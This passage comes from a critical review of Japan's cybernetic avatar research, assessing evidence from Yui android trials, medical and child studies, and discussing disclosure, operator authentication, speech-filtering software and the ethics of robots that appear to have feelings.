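Yui evidently worked better for the interlocutor than for the operator, unsurprisingly, since the interlocutor had a moving body in the room and the operator had the view from a single camera. This is awkward for a project whose main purpose is to free the operator from the limits of space. Controlling Yui was not the main difficulty, since 92.3% of operators found it intuitive and their median score for physical strain was 17.5 out of 100. Fewer, 73.1%, felt that Yui did what they intended. The researchers had restricted the arms to protect the motors,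 the fingers could not move fully, and the lower eyelids were fixed.

The answers about future use deserve little weight. All but five of the 52 operators said they would like to use such an avatar, including at least 11 of the 16 who rated the experience worse than a video call. These operators may have been curious or polite, or had some special use in mind.

Among interlocutors, 91.8% found Yui's behaviour humanlike and 89.8% felt that it conveyed the operator's emotions and intentions well. People who had never met the operator were more likely to give the strongest ratings, which Shinkawa and colleagues take as a hint that avatars could help strangers form relationships. But the percentages correspond to very few people: 3 of 14 strangers and 3 of 35 acquaintances for co-presence, and 5 strangers and 3 acquaintances for emotions and intentions. Another possible explanation is that people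 who know the operator notice more of what the robot leaves out.

In a separate test, 16 visitors talked with a trained researcher through Yui. Fifteen felt co-presence, and 13 found it better than a video call. The researchers suggest that skilled operators produce a better experience. However, this group gave Yui slightly fewer positive ratings for human likeness than the visitors who met untrained operators, and was less willing to use it. The test was too small for any of these differences to mean much.

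The study's main weakness is that it had no control condition. Nobody in it made a video call or used a simpler robot, so participants compared Yui with video calls from memory. They had also chosen to attend an event with technology demonstrations, and a two-minute conversation is too short for the novelty to wear off. The researchers excluded 15 of the 118 respondents because the robot had malfunctioned, so the results only describe Yui when it worked. The study supports the conclusion that most people feel some co-presence when they briefly try a working Yui, but it can't show that the android's body is the reason.

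A group at Nagoya University suspected that people who join a meeting by video are easily ignored by those in the room, and that an avatar with a humanlike presence would reduce the problem. According to the project's report, a laboratory experiment indicated that this may be true, but the report gives no figures.

### Does a humanlike body help?

Yui looks like a child because its designers wanted a robot that anyone would find approachable. To test the effect of this choice, Nakata's group showed about 300 people videos of childlike and adult characters. The characters were computer-generated because a direct comparison with an adult android was difficult. The group measured whether viewers sympathised with what the characters said or changed their opinions. The characters' appearance made no clear difference to how many people changed their minds.

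This is weak evidence against the childlike design. Fewer than 20% of viewers changed their opinion, which left little room for a difference between the characters. The researchers also suspect that the childlike character did not seem childlike enough to viewers. They plan to repeat the test with real conversations. So far, the project has no evidence that looking like a child makes an avatar more persuasive.

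Another result suggests that the robot may not need to copy the operator's movements. A group at the research institute RIKEN used software to generate a teleoperated agent's gestures from the operator's speech and the behaviour of the person talking to the agent. People's impressions of this agent did not differ significantly from their impressions of one that reproduced the operator's real movements through motion capture. The group considers this a success because the generated gestures did not seem strange. If the result also holds for androids, much of Yui's body tracking may add little for the person talking to the android, although the operator might still miss the feeling of control. The report does not give the number of participants, and a small experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

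Some evidence favours a less humanlike robot. Researchers at ATR took blood samples from people who talked through Telenoid, an older teleoperated robot with a deliberately minimal design, and from people who talked face to face. The stress hormone cortisol tended to fall with Telenoid, while a marker of oxidative stress rose in the face-to-face conversations. The researchers suggest that the simple design may reduce stress, but the project's summary reports a different marker for each condition, so the two can't be compared directly from it.

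### Doctors and patients as operators

The project began its medical work well before these studies. By March 2023, it had tested avatars in mental health care at 12 medical and educational facilities, according to JST's *Development of a CA which has a humanlike presence and a lifelikeness* (2023).

The trial closest to Ishiguro's promises is on Hisaka, an island in Nagasaki Prefecture. For an hour each week, two psychiatric specialists operate an avatar in the island's clinic to support its doctor and nurses. The arrangement continued from the previous year, so it is more than a one-off demonstration, and it addresses a real shortage, since small islands have few specialists. But an hour a week falls far short of letting a small hospital work as well as a general one. The project has not reported how many patients benefited or whether their treatment changed. It has also not compared the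 avatar with a video call, which would be a strong alternative for advising colleagues.

Patients have also worked as operators. The researchers report that the psychiatric patients at Avatar Land, who normally have few social contacts, took part enthusiastically. In a related trial by a group at Nagasaki University, 40 participants used an avatar to approach strangers on five consecutive days, and 32 of them gained self-esteem and motivation. The group says the improvement carried over into daily life.

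This is some of the project's most promising evidence, because people benefit from taking part and the operator doesn't have to be cheaper than a shop assistant. But the report mentions no comparison group and doesn't define how large an improvement had to be. Five days of practice and attention from researchers might have helped without a robot. The same applies to the group's trials of interview practice with an avatar, after which 40 of 50 people with developmental disorders communicated better verbally and 40 of about 50 people with depression were less anxious.

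By the end of March 2025, about 150 older people had registered as volunteer operators for the Expo, against a target of 100. At Avatar Land, the project had tried paying such volunteers in points they could spend in local shops.

There is much less evidence that avatars extend an operator's abilities. Ishiguro's laboratory developed an interface for people who staff a company reception desk through a humanlike avatar. When a visitor approaches, it presents sounds in a way that makes operators feel they noticed the visitor themselves, much as people notice their own name across a noisy room, instead of ringing to alert them. Of 25 operators, 18 felt more aware of the situation. The laboratory then asked three people with physical disabilities, and two felt the same improvement.

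Across the two groups, 20 of 28 participants (71.4%) answered positively, just above the project's target of 70%. One fewer positive answer would have put the result below the target, as it was among the disabled participants alone (two of three). The answers describe how operators felt, and the laboratory did not report whether they noticed more visitors or responded faster.

### Robots for young children

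Researchers at Osaka University used a pair of small tabletop robots in health checks for five-year-olds at a public health centre and a hospital. The children had to work out what a robot felt and solve a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. Children who did better had lower scores on a standard questionnaire for autistic traits.

The researchers conclude that robots are useful for assessing development. The correlation is encouraging, but the project's report does not give its strength. To support using robots for screening, researchers would also need to show how many children the test misses, how many it wrongly flags, and whether the robots do better than a nurse using a picture book.

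ATR tested a hugging robot with 89 children, some of them autistic, in sessions where it read stories aloud or helped them learn English. In a laboratory playroom, 83.0% of 47 children stayed until the end, as did about 95% of 42 children in a nursery. Both rates were well above the 70% target. Parents who watched the playroom sessions gave reassurance ratings significantly above the scale's midpoint. The robot held the children's attention and did not frighten many of them, but the researchers did not report whether the children learned any English.

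## Who is speaking: autonomy, identity and deception

People who meet an avatar can be wrong about three things: whether a person or software is talking to them, which person it is, and whether the machine has feelings or a life of its own. A label can show that software is talking, but someone has to check the operator's identity to confirm who is speaking. Neither measure stops people from responding to a machine with a friendly face as if it had feelings or a life of its own.

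### A person or software?

When an operator takes over from the software during a conversation, the robot's voice would normally change. To make the change less noticeable, Hiroshi Saruwatari's group at the University of Tokyo developed voice conversion that alters the operator's voice to fit the software's synthetic one. The group also estimates the noise around the robot to imitate the Lombard effect, the way people adjust their voices in noisy places. In a listening test with up to 28 people and 112 utterances, about nine in ten found the resulting speech more natural and faithful, according to the project's report for fiscal 2024.

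The report does not say whether listeners could tell the operator from the software. If the converter works as intended, they can't, and they lose the most obvious sign that a person has joined the conversation. The quality of the conversation is a poor guide to who is speaking, since people rated Kawahara's automatic system about as empathetic as a human operator. In the project's book, Ishiguro accepts that it may be hard to tell whether a person is speaking through an avatar or AI is acting on that person's intentions. He expects the boundary between humans and avatars to blur and welcomes this as the next step after diversity and inclusion.

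His colleagues are more cautious. In a later chapter of the same book, Nakano, Kanda and colleagues (2025), in *Cybernetic Avatars and Society*, present a first draft of guidelines for developers:

- **Disclosure:** it is "desirable" to tell people that AI is controlling the avatar while it is doing so.
- **Consent:** anyone who uses the records of an operator's work should have the operator's consent.
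- **Conduct:** developers should give both sides instructions against misusing the avatar, or build in functions that prevent misuse.

The draft guidelines are firmer about the operator's records than about the customer's right to know who is talking. They also cover only half of the disclosure problem, because they contain no instruction for shops to announce that a person is listening. A customer who thinks a robot is automatic may say things in front of it that they would not say to a stranger. The guidelines also do not mention customers' consent to being recorded.

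A robot can have a smooth voice and still be labelled honestly, because a light or a line of text could show who is in control without interrupting the conversation. The difficulty is commercial, since some customers would ask for a person as soon as they learned that the robot was automatic, and the shop would save less labour than it had hoped. This is a good reason not to leave disclosure up to the developer.

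A label would also need careful wording, because a person and software often produce a sentence together. Ishiguro and colleagues describe five ways of operating an android, in which the operator contributes less and less:

| The operator provides | The software provides |
|---|---|
| Voice and facial expression | Movements that fit both |
| Voice only | An estimate of the emotion, and movements |
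| The main points | Wording, voice and movements |
| Instructions | The speech |
| Behaviour for the avatar to observe | A guess at the operator's intentions, and actions based on it |

When the operator provides only the main points, the software chooses the words. Every row of the table involves software, so a notice that AI is "in operation" could stay on permanently and give the customer no information. It would be more useful to tell customers whether a person is following the conversation and will take responsibility for what the robot says.

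### When software edits the conversation

Takayuki Kanda's group at Kyoto University works on what the project calls moral computing, software that corrects inappropriate behaviour by an avatar. The group expects operators to be ruder from behind a screen than in person, especially when they are tired or inexperienced.

In one experiment, 23 people operated a robot security guard and had to admonish actors who smoked or dropped litter. The operators could say what they liked. Software identified what they meant with 96% accuracy, and the robot said something suitably polite instead. The software reduced the operators' workload score from 63 to 46 out of 100, but it did not significantly change ratings of the robot's politeness.

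A second experiment used a robot cashier in a simulated burger restaurant. Software classified operators as competent or not from their speech, let the competent ones speak freely and replaced the others' words with preset phrases. It classified 94% of operators correctly. Among 21 pairs of participants, those playing customers found the poor operators more polite and their service more satisfying when the software replaced their words. But each operator acted as both a good worker and a bad one, and real workers are rarely so easy to tell apart.

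Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that such filters restrict what workers can say and increase their employer's control over them. The group has since used language models to take the aggression out of customers' remarks before the operator hears them. Other filters rewrite what operators say to children and older people, because operators tend to talk down to children and be overly considerate towards older people. Both preferred to be treated normally.

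When filters alter speech in both directions, neither person hears exactly what the other said. This may be harmless in an exchange about litter, but if a customer makes a threat or an operator gives medical advice, somebody needs access to the original words. The label "a person is speaking" would also be only partly true.

### The minister's double

In October 2022, JST announced a trial with a Geminoid, or robot double, of Taro Kono, then Japan's digital minister. The researchers planned to test whether people felt that the minister himself was addressing them and whether they were more receptive to what he said. They also wanted to ask the public whether a double's actions should count as its operator's.

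Kono later operated the robot in a commercial facility and explained the Digital Agency's work to passers-by. During the trial, the team asked people in a survey whether they accepted influential figures using avatars, but JST's progress summary omits the questions and answers. The trial demonstrated that a minister could work this way, but it is not evidence that the public approved or found him more persuasive.

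An earlier study gives some reason to doubt that a double fully replaces the person. Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita (2007) had a few children talk with a Geminoid. One was the daughter of the man it was modelled on. The children gradually got used to the android, but it did not fully convey the operator's personal presence. A case study of a few children is weak evidence of how adults would react to a politician they know only from television.

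JST argues for building a lifelike double on the grounds that some jobs require a particular person, such as an official who must explain a decision. The double gives the impression that this person is there. JST also recognises the danger that people may identify the double with the person even when someone else, or AI, is operating it.

At the unveiling, Kono joked that he would send the robot to a Budget Committee meeting if parliament approved. This would be much like a video link if Kono operated the robot himself, because he would hear the questions and be accountable for his answers. If an aide or AI operated it, the committee would be hearing answers that weren't Kono's from a robot with his face.

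Even when the right person is operating an avatar, software may shape part of the impression it makes. JST says that the project has made an android behave more expressively and hospitably than its own operator. In another experiment, the project's researchers changed how often a robot looked away but kept its voice the same, and ratings of how extraverted the robot seemed changed by one point on a seven-point scale. If a politician spoke through such an avatar, an audience that judged the politician partly by manner could be judging the software.

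### Who answers for what a double says?

In law an avatar is a thing, according to Nakano and colleagues, so it can't be responsible for anything itself. When a person operates it live, the natural answer is that the operator is responsible for what it says. Automatic speech is harder, and the chapter discusses three proposals that Ian Kerr and Fumio Shimpo set out in 2000 for contracts made by software:

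1. Make the software a legal person, like a company.
2. Treat its acts as those of the person who uses it.
3. Adapt the Roman law on slaves, who had no legal personality but could make certain contracts.

The chapter does not choose between them. The second is clearly the best for a minister's double, because it gives the minister a reason to limit what the software can say. If the double were a legal person, the minister could blame it for a false statement. For commercial services, the chapter argues that a company would be irresponsible to leave all liability with operators or users, and it suggests insurance as one remedy. That argument is sensible, since the company chooses the software and may even rewrite the operator's words.

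Election law is much stricter. According to the chapter, Japan's interior ministry counts a three-dimensional avatar as a puppet, and candidates may not use puppets made in their own likeness. So Kono could explain government policy through his Geminoid but not campaign through it. Candidates may use on-screen avatars on their websites and social media.

The distinction makes little sense as a protection against deception, because an on-screen likeness is easier to copy and distribute than an android. It also prevents a candidate who is in hospital or can't speak from using a robot to give speeches in the street. A rule requiring the candidate to control the robot would allow this and still prevent an unattended double from campaigning.

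### Proving who is in control

Ishiguro has called for an "avatar authentication mechanism" so that people can check the identity of an avatar that claims to be, say, a police officer or a doctor. Harumichi Yuasa's group at Meiji University found that people sell police and other official uniforms online, so a uniform on a robot is weak evidence of its identity.

Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, leads the Goal 1 project responsible for this problem. In *実施状況報告書 2023 年度版*, he lists three elements of a trustworthy system: authenticating the user, authenticating the avatar, and notarisation (formal attestation). His project has designed an avatar assessment scheme and a certification mark, which it used at the Expo.

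In its 2025 review, JST praised the mark and gave the project an A. But the panel found that the project's face recognition fell short of international standards when used alone, and that it was unclear whether combining several biometric checks would be practical. It told the team to measure its work against outside benchmarks, such as those of the American standards institute NIST.

These weaknesses concern the most important part of the system. A mark on a robot can show that somebody has assessed the machine or the service, but it can't show who is operating the robot now, because operators change during the day. Confirming who is operating it requires repeated checks on the operator.

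Such checks need not end anonymity, which Ishiguro considers one of the attractions of avatars. A platform could verify that an operator is a qualified nurse without telling the patient the operator's name. Someone who sells souvenirs through a cartoon character has even less reason to reveal their identity. A double of a living person is different, because its appearance suggests that this person is speaking.

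### Feelings that nobody has

Some of the project's robots are designed to seem alive. One approached visitors at Grand Green Osaka and greeted them, and 66.7% replied. The researchers report that people sensed more life in it than in small animals such as pigeons and turtles. But this comparison used only the 70% of participants who had rated the robot most highly, so it is weak evidence about the average visitor.

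Another of the project's systems is meant to listen to older people. It picks out a key word and estimates whether the remark is positive or negative, so if someone mentions having eaten a cake, it may repeat "Cake?", ask what kind, or say that it was nice. It can also laugh when the speaker laughs. Ishiguro and colleagues say that these responses show interest and empathy, though the system, which runs on a laptop, produces only the outward signs of both.

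Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey, who write on robot ethics, object to this kind of design in *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021). They argue that deception depends on the false belief created, so a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to. Its appearance and behaviour can make people overestimate its abilities or think that it has feelings. They consider this wrong when it causes harm, for example when people trust the robot too much or leave a vulnerable person in its care.

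The philosopher John Danaher offers the best reply in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). He argues that we also judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, so if a robot consistently behaves as if it had a feeling, a difference in its inner workings is not enough to make that behaviour deceptive. In his view, the serious wrong occurs when a robot hides an ability it has, such as when it appears to look away while its camera keeps recording.

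Danaher's reply does not work for the listening system, because the system behaves like a sympathetic person for only a few sentences. A real friend would remember the conversation, worry or offer help. The Sharkeys' argument applies fully if older people come to rely on the system in place of human company. It applies less to a short chat in a shop, where a mistaken impression of warmth does little harm.

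When a live operator controls the android, a person who feels understood by it may be right, because the operator can understand and care. That belief becomes false if software adds sympathy that the operator does not feel, or turns an angry remark into a polite one. In playback mode, as with Yui at the Expo, the android replays a real person's expressions, but nobody is responding to the visitor.

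Danaher's worry about hidden abilities, however, applies more strongly to teleoperated robots than to many autonomous ones, because a teleoperated robot may conceal a person who is watching and listening. A cute robot that seems too simple to understand a private conversation disguises an operator better than an android that looks like an adult.

### The android as a mirror

Ishiguro has a different reason for making robots humanlike. He told Arab News Japan that they are "a kind of a mirror to reflect our humanities". The argument depends on people responding to an android partly as they respond to a person. If they do, researchers can change its gaze, voice or face one at a time, which is hard to do with a human, and find out which features make someone seem present.

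This is a good argument for laboratory research, and it works equally well when participants know they are talking to a machine. It does not justify hiding this from customers, who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Asked about the ethics of replacing everyday human contact with avatars, Ishiguro said it depended on the application. This is true, but his answer leaves open who should decide which applications are acceptable.

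The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018) that Japanese humanoids tend to reproduce conventional ideas about gender and the family, and that the government promotes robots as a way to deal with an ageing population without changing those conventions. Her objection concerns how robots look and what jobs they do more than any false beliefs people have about them, so it applies whether or not a person is operating them.

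An example from Ishiguro's circle supports her. Researchers trained Erica, an android that looks like a young woman, to laugh along with people, using speed-dating conversations in which male students talked to the robot while amateur actresses operated it. Critics said Erica had learned submissive behaviour. Nakano and colleagues reply that it is uncertain how much gendered robots contribute to inequality, and that designers could make assertive female robots, caring male ones or neutral ones.

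Ishiguro would answer that avatars free people from discrimination based on their bodies. An avatar may help an individual operator, but it requires the person facing prejudice to hide and leaves the prejudice unchanged.

Other scholars have been less critical. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Expo Dream Spheres and Tech Utopias* treats Ishiguro's Expo pavilion as an example of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of the future built around technology. Frederik Vejlin of Aarhus University takes a similar approach in *Speculative Experiments and Cybernetic Sociality* (2025), a conference paper on the pavilion. He relates Ishiguro's plans to Japan's history, politics and population rather than dismissing them as "transhumanist dystopias". Vejlin wrote the paper to prepare for fieldwork, so it analyses the vision rather than visitors' responses.

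### What the public worries about

The project surveyed people in Japan, the United States and Spain about avatars. In all three countries, the greatest worries were about the people using them:

- lending an avatar to someone who then impersonates its owner
- using an avatar to hide one's absence
- using several avatars to manipulate opinion

These worries relate closely to the project's work. Voice conversion makes it easier to hide an operator's absence, and the draft guidelines recommend that one person use several avatars to raise productivity. The survey therefore strengthens the case for disclosure and for checks on operators.

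The countries differed on other matters. Respondents in Japan worried most about how avatars represent race and religion, and those in Spain about gender stereotypes. Avatar use by minors caused much concern in Spain and the United States but little in Japan. The project concludes that different countries need different rules, but its report gives no percentages or sample sizes for judging how large the differences were.

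Ishiguro believes that Japan accepts robots and animated characters more readily than Western countries do. An experiment with 54 people in Japan and 54 in Sweden partly supports this. The Japanese participants tended to feel closer to robots and on-screen characters. But they were especially obedient to people, while the Swedes responded to requests from robots and people about equally.

Acceptance also does not prevent abuse. In trials at a museum and a university in Barcelona, researchers saw people insult, provoke or obstruct robots about as often as in Japan. They interviewed people about their motives and now plan to look for designs that don't invite such behaviour.

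When the robot is teleoperated, an operator may hear the insults. Software that softens them doesn't stop people from insulting the robot. Some people might behave better if they knew that a person was listening, and the project could test this cheaply by putting a sign saying so on some of its robots and comparing how often visitors abused the robots with and without signs.
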